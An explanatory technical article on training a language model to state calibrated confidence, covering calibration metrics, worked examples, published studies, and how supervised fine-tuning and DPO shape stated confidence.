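# Calibrating a language model's stated confidence with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation

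## What does it mean for stated confidence to match correctness?

A large language model can give a confidence along with its answer. Asked "What is 952 − 55?", it may reply "897" and add "Confidence: 61%". Researchers call such a figure, or a phrase like "fairly sure" in its place, stated or verbalised confidence. A user would want about 61 in 100 of the answers the model gives at 61% confidence to be correct. This can only be checked over a large batch of answers, because a single answer such as 897 is correct whether the stated confidence is 20% or 99%.

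In many published tests, language models state confidence that is too high. One remedy trains the model in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the model's training on example responses that include a confidence, which makes such responses more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Judging whether this works requires care about which confidence to measure and what counts as a match with correctness.

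### Stated confidence and token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a token-probability confidence, which doesn't require the model to state how sure it is. In a multiple-choice test, this confidence is the probability of the answer's letter, such as "B". It can differ from the stated confidence. A model can put a probability of 0.55 on "B" and then write that it is 95% sure, because "95%" is itself output, which training can shape separately from the answer.

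Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) gave the main reason for not reading token probability as confidence in a claim in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. Token probability measures how likely a particular wording is, so if a correct answer can be worded in twenty ways, each may get a low probability even when the claim is not in doubt. A common workaround is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True". This measure, usually written P(True), applies to the claim rather than its wording, but it still requires token probabilities, which commercial providers often withhold.

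Any model that writes text can state its confidence, and this is the only kind of confidence that someone reading the reply can see. But ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues caution in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) that the stated number may partly reflect the prompt's framing or a habit of following instructions, rather than the model's underlying uncertainty.

### Calibration, discrimination and three measures

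A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of the average confidence. A model that states 30% confidence for every correct answer and 20% for every incorrect one discriminates perfectly but is very poorly calibrated.

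The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n the total. The result depends somewhat on how many bins one chooses. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

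$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

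| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60% on all 100 answers | 90% on 60 answers, 30% on 40 |
| Correct answers | 60 of 100 | 51 of the 60, 9 of the 40 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.06 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |

All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its ECE is zero. Model B is a little overconfident in both of its bins, with 90% confidence against 85% accuracy in one and 30% against 22.5% in the other. Weighting these gaps by each bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.06. For Model B's Brier score, the 51 correct answers at 90% confidence contribute 0.01 each and the nine incorrect ones 0.81 each, while the nine correct answers at 30% contribute 0.49 each and the 31 incorrect ones 0.09 each. These add up to 15, and dividing by 100 answers gives 0.15. For AUROC, there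 are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Model B gives the correct answer higher confidence in 1,581 pairs and equal confidence in 738. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,581 + 369) / 2,400, or about 0.81.

Model A has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for spotting errors. It gives all 100 answers the same 60% confidence, which is its overall success rate, so someone who wants to recheck the doubtful answers can't tell which ones they are. With Model B, the same person can recheck the 40 answers marked 30% and will find 31 of the model's 40 mistakes.

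Model B is also easier to repair than Model A. Replacing every 90% from Model B with 85% and every 30% with 22.5% reduces its ECE to zero and leaves its AUROC unchanged. Relabelling can't help Model A, because it would still assign the same confidence to every answer. The same is true of a model that assigns 95% confidence to everything.

The Brier score responds to both properties. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model's stated confidence is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. Over a whole batch, the score equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for separating right answers from wrong ones, plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Model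 A has no penalty and no credit, so it scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model B has a penalty of about 0.004 and a credit of about 0.094.

The last part makes Brier scores hard to compare between models of different accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 four-option questions to 15 commercial models and compared their scores with that of a random guesser who always states 25% confidence, whose expected score is 0.1875. Five models did worse. One of them, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 0.191 while getting 67% of the questions right. Stating 67% confidence every time would have scored about 0.22, so its confidence did carry information. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the score of about 0.25 it would have got by always stating 55%, its actual accuracy. The same comparison matters when training changes a model's answers as well as its confidence, since either change can move the Brier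 score.

### Where the method came from

Lin and colleagues describe their work as the first to show a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in ordinary language. They fine-tuned OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's own answer (right or wrong), and a confidence equal to GPT-3's measured accuracy on that type of problem. If GPT-3 got 30% of a type right, every answer of that type was labelled 30%. They kept the answers fixed because they wanted to improve the stated confidence, not the arithmetic.

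They then tested the model on different kinds of problem. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.374 for the untrained model's token probabilities and 0.341 for a constant guess carried over from the training set. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, no better than the constant (0.153) and worse than token probabilities (0.104). Supervised training therefore can produce a usable stated confidence, but not one that reliably beats the alternatives. The training labels also partly share Model A's problem, because every problem of one type gets the same number. They acknowledge that 10 × 10 = 100 may therefore carry a low confidence because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3.

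A year later, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) studied stated confidence without further training in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They prompted five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to give an answer and a probability, and compared that probability with a confidence drawn from the model's own answer distribution. Because the providers of several models did not release token probabilities, they estimated this second confidence by sampling ten answers and counting how often the most common one came up. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using the stated probability instead lowered ECE from 0.140 to 0.068 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.078 to 0.024 for GPT-4. Asking for several candidate answers with a probability for each often improved calibration further. On science exam questions, however, Claude 1's stated confidence had a higher ECE than the sampling estimate, 0.265 against 0.216.

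Better calibration did not always bring better discrimination either. Tian and colleagues also measured a model's accuracy on only its most confident answers, across all possible cut-offs, which they label "AUC" (not the same as AUROC). On TriviaQA, GPT-4's stated confidence scored slightly lower on this measure than its sampled probabilities, 0.937 against 0.950.

In smaller open models, which provide most of the direct evidence on two-stage training, stated confidence tends to be less well calibrated than token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, a 2026 audit, measured both on the same questions. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, had an ECE of 0.783 for stated confidence and 0.497 for token probabilities, and only 16% of its answers were correct. The earlier finding that stated confidence is better calibrated came from the large chat models of 2023 and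 does not hold for every model that someone might want to train.

### How far off current models are

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, isolated one source of overconfidence. They gave six open models, of 4 to 70 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer either appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation or came from the user. On MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, the models' stated confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be their own. For GPT-5.2, a commercial OpenAI model, the gap was 11 points. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore lowers overconfidence without any training.

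In the same experiment, under ordinary chat conditions, the stated percentage had a higher ECE than P(True) in all six open models (for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.51 compared with 0.23). These values are not comparable with an ECE calculated only on the answers a model chooses, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn, and three of the four are always wrong. Confidences in four mutually exclusive options should still add up to 100%, but the average totals ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method of asking, when the answers appeared in the model's own turn.

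How overconfident a model looks depends heavily on how hard the test is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, while nearly all of them were underconfident on easy science questions. To vary only difficulty, the researchers had models guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years, then checked those chances against life tables. For the narrowest margin, the models' stated confidence was 34%, but the true chance was under 10%. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that difficulty directly affects accuracy,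 while confidence tracks difficulty only loosely. Because of this pattern, training that only lowers every stated confidence will improve ECE on a hard test and can worsen it on an easy one.

Results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of mid-2026, vary about as widely. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence was 0.1 points above its accuracy, while some earlier models were off by nearly 30. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, it stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave the model's Ultra version 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. It put its chance of resolving them at 62% on average and resolved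 about 10%, for an ECE of 0.513. Its calibration was very poor, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it resolved than to those it did not. Because it had some discrimination, relabelling could in principle correct much of the error.

Current models can be overconfident or underconfident. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that, when naming a text's author, Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly underconfident, with 15% stated confidence and 17% accuracy, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was overconfident, with 43% stated confidence and 5% accuracy.

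Confidence that doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones is harder to fix than confidence that is too high or too low on average. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test of judging authors' ages, the correlation between GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence and its correctness was indistinguishable from zero, and for three of the six models tested it was negative. Small models often state nearly the same confidence for every answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong. Lowering such a model's confidence from 99% to 70% on every question would correct the average but wouldn't help a user find the mistakes. Training has to make the model state higher confidence when it is right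 than when it is wrong.

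## What happens in each of the two training stages?

Both stages train a model on its own answers, so someone first has to collect and grade those answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, went through the whole sequence with two open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The models had to write a passage about a person, place or other subject and put a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. The steps were as follows:

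1. The untrained model wrote a passage about each subject, without any confidence scores.
2. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, compared each sentence with web pages about the subject and graded its factual correctness from 0 to 10.
3. The researchers attached each grade to its sentence, as the confidence that the model should have stated.
4. They ran SFT on these passages for one epoch (one pass through the data).
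5. They built preference pairs. The preferred response was the passage with the grades as its scores, and the rejected response was the same passage with wrong scores drawn at random.
6. They ran DPO for one more epoch, starting from the SFT checkpoint, which is the saved model from step 4.

Other studies use different graders, targets and pairs, and some add further training between SFT and DPO.

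### Where the confidence targets come from

The simplest target is a hard label from one graded answer: 100% if the answer is correct and 0% if it isn't. These labels are right on average, so if a model gets a question right 60% of the time, the labels on its answers average 60%. But the model learns how probable each confidence statement is, rather than the average. If it can't tell its right answers to this question from its wrong ones, it ends up writing "100%" with probability 0.6 and "0%" with probability 0.4. Always taking the most probable output then gives "100%" every time.

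Using the success rate over several samples as the target avoids this, because the model then has a single confidence statement to learn for each question. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, sampled ten answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and used the share of correct answers as the target, so six correct answers give a target of 60%. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, though. When the true success rate is 50%, the measured rate is off by 20 points or more about a third of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time with 50 samples.

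The success rate also gives every answer to a question the same target, so the four wrong answers get 60% as well. Lin and colleagues' labels had the same weakness. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) averages the success rate with the hard label. On a question with a 60% success rate, a correct answer then gets a target of 80% and an incorrect one 30%, so the targets distinguish right answers from wrong ones while still averaging 60%.

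For long answers, researchers usually rely on a grader's score because the same sentence rarely recurs often enough across samples to give a success rate. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o's grades directly. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) used a fact-checking program that looks for evidence on each claim. A second language model then rewrote the stated confidence to above 0.8 for a supported claim, about 0.5 for an inconclusive one and near 0 for an unsupported one.

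A grade of 7 out of 10 can mean that a sentence is mostly right, and "inconclusive" means that the program found no decisive evidence, not that the claim is true half the time. Neither score is a frequency. A model trained on these targets learns to predict the grader's scores, including the mistaken ones. The grader need not be a stronger model, though. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a frozen copy of the model being trained, the results after DPO were only slightly worse.

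### Supervised fine-tuning

The SFT loss is the cross-entropy, summed over the tokens of the target response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the t-th token of the target response, and y_<t is the sequence of tokens before it. π_θ is the probability the model computes with its current weights θ, and the logarithm is natural. A target token with probability 0.02 adds 3.9 to the loss, and one with probability 0.5 adds 0.7. Training changes the weights to reduce the sum.

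When a response consists of an answer a followed by a confidence c, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, a)$$

Training on the answer tokens raises the probability of that answer, whether or not it is correct, while training on the confidence that follows teaches the model which confidence to state after it. Suppose a model answers "952 − 55" with 897 (correct) 60% of the time and 887 (incorrect) 40% of the time, and someone builds a training set with equal numbers of both to get enough examples of low confidence. The loss on the answer tokens is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares in the training set, so training pulls the model towards giving each answer half the time. Its accuracy on this question would fall from 60% to 50%, even if every example had a perfect confidence label. If the training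 set keeps the model's own proportions, the pull is much weaker because the model already gives the answers at those rates.

Leaving the tokens of incorrect answers out of the loss keeps training from making those answers more probable, while the model still receives them as context for the confidence. Jang and colleagues leave out all reasoning and answer tokens, correct or not, and compute the loss only on the confidence. Wang and colleagues leave out only those of incorrect responses, so the model is also trained on its correct solutions.

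Training can still change the model's answers when the answer tokens are left out of the loss, because the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence. After Jang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B in this way, its average response on GSM8K grew from 227 to 289 tokens and its accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%. Its stated confidence improved far more, with ECE falling from 0.207 to 0.057 and AUROC rising from 0.51, about chance, to 0.81.

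They also repeated the training with random confidence labels. ECE was about 0.05 higher than with the correct labels, but still only about half of the untrained model's value. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement in ECE therefore didn't depend on matching the labels to the questions. A low ECE after SFT is weak evidence that the model has learned which of its answers to doubt, and AUROC is the better check.

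Another limitation of cross-entropy is that it treats confidence scores as unrelated tokens. If the target is 7, the loss is the same whether the model puts its remaining probability on 6 or on 0. Zhang and colleagues looked at the most probable scores after one factually correct sentence. In descending order, these were 10, 0 and 1 for the SFT model, and 10, 9, 8 and 7 for the DPO model. A single sentence can only illustrate the problem. Replacing cross-entropy with a loss based on numerical distance did not improve the SFT model's calibration, so ignoring the order of the scores is probably not SFT's only weakness.

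### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. That older procedure first trains a separate reward model on people's choices between responses, and then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. DPO pursues the same goal with one loss, computed directly on the pairs:

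$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma(\beta m)\bigr], \qquad m = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$$

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The preferred response is y_w (w for "winner") and the rejected one is y_l (l for "loser"). The model in training is π_θ, and the reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of it from the start of training. Δ(y) is the change in the log-probability of response y since training began, and the margin m is Δ(y_w) − Δ(y_l). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β is a positive setting, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs.

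The table works through one pair with β = 0.1. It shows the starting point and two different results of training.

| | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | Change, preferred | Change, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −12 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Result A | −11 | −13 | +1 | −3 | 4 | 0.513 |
| Result B | −14 | −16 | −2 | −6 | 4 | 0.513 |

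In result A, the margin is 1 − (−3) = 4. Multiplying by β gives 0.4, σ(0.4) is about 0.599, and the loss is the negative logarithm of 0.599, which is about 0.513. Result B has the same margin and therefore the same loss. But in result A the preferred response has become 2.7 times as likely as it was, while in result B it has fallen to about 14% of its original probability. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so the probability lost by the two responses in result B has gone to responses outside the pair.

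*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an extreme example with three possible responses. The model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the preferred response, 0 to the rejected one, and 0.8 to a third that no one has compared with either. The DPO loss is zero, but the SFT loss is not, because it would be zero only if the preferred response had a probability of 1.

DPO's gradient shows how training reaches such results. For a single pair with margin m, training moves the weights in this direction:

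$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr]$$

One term in the bracket makes the preferred response more likely, and the other makes the rejected response less likely. The factor in front sets the strength of both effects. With β = 0.1, this factor is 0.05 at the start, 0.04 at a margin of 4, and below 0.001 at a margin of 50, so pairs that the model already separates widely have little further effect on the model. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

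A smaller β also permits, and in practice encourages, larger departures from the reference model, because reducing the loss on a pair then takes a larger margin. Reaching a loss of 0.1 takes a margin of about 22.5 with β = 0.1 but only 4.5 with β = 0.5.

DPO pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, but the preferred response can still become less likely because both depend on the same weights. If they share most of their text, pushing the rejected response down tends to pull the preferred one down too. *DPO-Shift* (2025) names this similarity as an important cause. It also reports that after DPO both kinds of response were much less likely than under the SFT model, even on test data. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm adds to the effect. If both responses start with a probability of 0.10, raising the preferred one to 0.15 adds 0.41 to the margin, while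 lowering the rejected one to 0.05 adds 0.69.

During DPO, the preferred response's probability can fall even as the loss falls, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. This can be harmless, because the probability may move to another wording of the same answer, but it seldom reverses by itself. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch became even less likely in each of the next three. Anyone who trains confidence with DPO should therefore track the probability of the preferred responses as well as the loss.

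### Why supervised fine-tuning comes first

The first reason for SFT is that it directly teaches the model to state its confidence. In most confidence pairs, both responses already contain a confidence statement, so comparing them does little to teach the model to make one. Even with SFT, the format can be fragile, and training failed altogether when Jang and colleagues left out the question that asks for a confidence. Liu and Wang found that after SFT alone, their model often wrote claims that were off-topic or impossible to check, so they added a round of reinforcement learning before DPO to correct this.

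SFT also has to make a range of confidence statements reasonably likely. Wang and colleagues sampled answers to maths problems from three untrained open models, and fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. DPO only measures change relative to the reference model. If an untrained model writes "30%" after one answer in 10,000, DPO can make that statement ten times as likely, and the model will still write it only once in 1,000 answers. SFT raises the probability directly, until "30%" is about as common as it is in the training examples. The problem is worse when researchers sample both responses in a pair from the model, because a model that always states 95% never produces two different confidences to compare. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by writing the confidence values into the pairs, but a statement that was very rare before DPO can still be rare afterwards.

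Finally, SFT supplies the reference model for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference because, in the standard procedure, it generates the responses in the preference pairs. When no such model is available, they create one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. Either way, the reference model gives a reasonable probability to text like that in the pairs. Without this fine-tuning, the reference model may assign a very low probability to every response with a confidence statement, and DPO would then measure its changes from a poor starting point.

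### Does the order matter in practice?

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, compared SFT alone, DPO alone and both in sequence. They trained GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
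| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

SFT followed by DPO did best, but it beat SFT alone by only 0.18 points. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and don't treat the differences as statistically significant. DPO without SFT did almost as well, which might suggest that the first stage is unnecessary.

However, almost none of the reasons for having that stage apply to this task. The model chooses between two labels through a special output layer, so it has no format to learn, and neither label is rare. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang print also leaves out the reference model. With only two labels, that loss is the SFT loss with the difference between the two labels' scores multiplied by β. Two losses this similar are unlikely to lead to very different accuracy.

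The second task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. Two ways of building the preference pairs for DPO raised the overlap with Shakespeare's text by 0.19 and 0.28 points over SFT alone, and a third brought no gain. The SFT model's score varied by about as much between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.28.

Larger models that write free text seem to depend more on SFT. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) tested general preference training on models up to Llama 3.1 8B and found that DPO alone often failed to beat SFT and needed a model that had already gone through SFT. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), where the task was to find security flaws in code, more epochs of SFT led to better results after DPO. ORPO, which combines a supervised and a preference loss in one stage, depended less on the earlier training.

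After SFT, DPO may mainly make the model more consistent. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares the two stages on formal logic problems, with models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. At 4 billion, the SFT and DPO models both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO model alone solved another 25, and the SFT model alone solved another 8. DPO more clearly improved how reliably the model solved the same problems on repeated attempts. If this carries over to confidence, DPO should mainly change how often the model chooses each of the statements it learned to make during SFT.

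Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of SFT and DPO for stated confidence. After one epoch of SFT, they gave Llama 3 8B a second epoch of either SFT or DPO and had it score fixed passages from their main test set. The Brier score was 0.091 after more SFT and 0.060 after DPO. On a version of ECE for graded correctness, the scores were 0.152 after more SFT and 0.050 after DPO. DPO's advantage therefore doesn't come from longer training alone. However, GPT-4o both graded correctness and supplied the training targets.

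Liu and Wang's results are less uniform, with DPO improving discrimination on both tests but calibration on only one. They measured Llama 3.1 8B before and after the DPO stage, which followed SFT and the extra round of reinforcement learning. On FactBench, a set of varied factual requests, AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.648, but ECE stayed about the same (0.157 before, 0.159 after) and the Brier score worsened from 0.200 to 0.214. On biographies, AUROC rose from 0.618 to 0.688 and ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.195.

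Neither study trained a model with DPO alone, so neither shows how much of the result depends on starting with SFT. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), one of two studies that come closer, trained Qwen3 4B on the same data with either SFT or DPO, using the original instruction-tuned model as DPO's reference. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO made calibration worse. But the rejected responses were wrong labels or, for maths and trivia questions, empty text. Such pairs train a model to answer correctly, or to answer at all, but not how confident to be. The poor result may therefore be due to the pairs rather than the missing SFT stage.

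*Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) used DPO to train stated confidence, apparently on instruction-tuned models without a separate SFT stage. Afterwards, Mistral 7B stated a confidence between 40% and 50% for most questions, while Gemma 2 9B's stated confidence hardly changed. Both results are consistent with the models never having learned to use the whole scale. But DPO trained the models to match their stated confidence to their token-probability confidence rather than to their correctness, which could also have produced Mistral's narrow range.

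## Can training on preferences teach a model a probability?

A preference pair records which of two responses is better, but not what confidence would have been right. If a model correctly answers "897", the pair ranks "Confidence: 90%" above "Confidence: 30%" whether the model's true chance of being right was 65%, 75% or 99%. Information about probability comes only from how often each statement wins over many pairs. If "90%" wins seven times out of ten after answers of a certain kind, about 70% of those answers are correct. DPO's loss determines how this win rate affects the model.

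### One answer and two confidence statements

Take an answer that is correct with probability p, which the model can follow with either "high" or "low". When the answer is correct, "high" is the preferred response and "low" the rejected one. When it is incorrect, they swap places. Let m be the change in the log-probability of "high" since training began, minus the change for "low". Averaged over many such pairs, the DPO loss is:

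$$L(m) = -p\,\log \sigma(\beta m) - (1-p)\,\log \sigma(-\beta m)$$

Its derivative is β(σ(βm) − p), which is zero when σ(βm) = p. The best margin is therefore logit(p)/β, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). The answer is the same in both responses, so it cancels out and leaves only the odds of the two statements:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{high})}{\pi_\theta(\text{low})} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{high})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{low})} + \frac{\text{logit}(p)}{\beta}$$

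These figures are derived from the loss, not measured in an experiment. If the reference model is equally likely to write either word, DPO raises the odds p/(1 − p) to the power 1/β. With p = 0.7, the odds start at 7 to 3. At β = 0.1 they become about 4,800 to 1, so the model writes "high" 99.98% of the time. At β = 1 they stay at 7 to 3, and it writes "high" 70% of the time. The table gives this percentage for other values, under the same assumption about the reference model.

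| Chance that the answer is correct | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 88% | 60% | 55% | 53% |
| 60% | 98% | 69% | 60% | 55% |
| 70% | 99.98% | 84% | 70% | 60% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 75% |

Even at β = 1, outputting "high" 70% of the time is different from stating 70%. Someone who asks once gets either "high" or "low", chosen at random. If the model always takes its most probable output, it outputs "high" whenever p is above 0.5, whatever the value of β. Supervised training on hard labels has the same weakness. A small β makes this worse, because even repeated sampling then almost never produces "low".

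In two-stage training, SFT has already shaped the reference, so its probabilities are usually uneven. Suppose SFT has taught the model to say "high" 70% of the time after answers that are right 70% of the time. DPO with β = 1 then squares the odds, raising the share to 84%. If the reference already matches the win rate, any β makes the model more extreme, although a large β does so only slightly.

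A large β does little to correct a badly miscalibrated reference model. If the reference outputs "high" 99.9% of the time after an answer with only a 30% chance of being right, DPO with β = 0.1 cuts this to 17%, but β = 1 only cuts it to 99.8%.

DPO does learn the probability in one sense. At the optimum σ(βm) equals p, so anyone who has the token probabilities of both the trained model and the reference model can compute the margin m, then σ(βm), and recover 0.7. A person reading the reply doesn't have those token probabilities.

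The derivation rests on several assumptions:

- The two responses differ only in the confidence statement.
- The model can set the odds separately for each kind of answer it can tell apart, and p is the success rate within that kind.
- There are unlimited pairs, and training continues until the loss is at its minimum.

Real training breaks the last assumption in two ways. First, most answers appear in only one pair, with one winner, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so it has no finite optimum. A 70% win rate then affects the model only because it treats similar answers alike. Second, training usually stops after a few epochs, perhaps before the margin reaches the 8.5 implied by β = 0.1. The 99.98% therefore shows the direction of the effect, but a real model may end up more or less extreme. The derivation also fixes only the odds between the two words, so other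 text can still gain or lose probability.

### Why middle values have to win pairs

A useful confidence scale has more than two values. Suppose the model can state 0%, 50% or 100%. If every preference pair compares a response stating 100% with one stating 0%, 50% never appears in the loss, so training does not directly make it more likely. If 50% appears only in rejected responses, training makes it less and less likely.

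A model may still rarely say "50%" even if 50% is preferred in some pairs. Suppose 0%, 50% and 100% are paired with each other equally often, and the higher number is preferred when the answer is correct and the lower number when it is incorrect. At p = 0.7, 50% is preferred to 0% in seven pairs out of ten, but 100% is preferred to 50% just as often. Minimising the loss over the three pairings, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the three numbers equal probability, produces a model that says "100%" about 99.7% of the time and "50%" about 0.3% of the time, even though 50% is closer to the true 70%.

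Choosing the winner by Brier score gives the same result if each pair depends on one graded answer. When the answer is correct, the higher number always scores better, and the pair records only which number won, not by how much. For 70% to become the most likely stated confidence, it generally has to beat both higher and lower numbers more than half the time. One way to do this is to prefer the number closest to the success rate over several samples. Zhang and colleagues' pairs also let middle values win, because the preferred response carries the grader's score, which can be a 6 or a 7.

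### What ordinary DPO does to confidence

Most DPO training doesn't involve confidence statements. The pairs contrast a better answer with a worse one, and researchers then check how the model's token probabilities have changed. The derivation applies here too. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, a small β gives A far more than 70% of their combined probability.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this excess "preference collapse". They argue that it spreads to questions outside the training pairs. On a multiple-choice question, the model puts most of its probability on one option, whether or not that option is correct.

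The study tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained with DPO and one with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It calculated confidence from token probabilities, dividing the probability of the chosen letter by the total for A to D. Tulu, a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, had an ECE of 0.195 and an accuracy of 62.3%. For the other three models, ECE ranged from 0.142 to 0.201.

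These results show that models can be badly overconfident after DPO, but they are weaker evidence that DPO usually has this effect. Xiao and colleagues chose the four models partly because they were poorly calibrated, and left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B, which was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. They attribute the pattern to preference collapse but did not test that explanation, for example by varying β.

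In *CATTO*, Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026) compared the same model before and after DPO. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, and then ran DPO from that SFT checkpoint on pairs of correct and incorrect responses. They also measured confidence as a token probability, in this case that of the final label token. The table includes their own method, which adds a calibration loss to DPO.

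| Test | SFT: accuracy, ECE | SFT + DPO: accuracy, ECE | SFT + DPO + calibration loss: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench 2 | 62.9%, 0.217 | 65.4%, 0.194 | 64.1%, 0.151 |
| SNLI | 72.4%, 0.252 | 75.4%, 0.267 | 78.5%, 0.191 |
| ANLI | 71.2%, 0.247 | 72.0%, 0.247 | 72.5%, 0.225 |
| TLDR | 62.2%, 0.281 | 63.9%, 0.285 | 64.3%, 0.260 |
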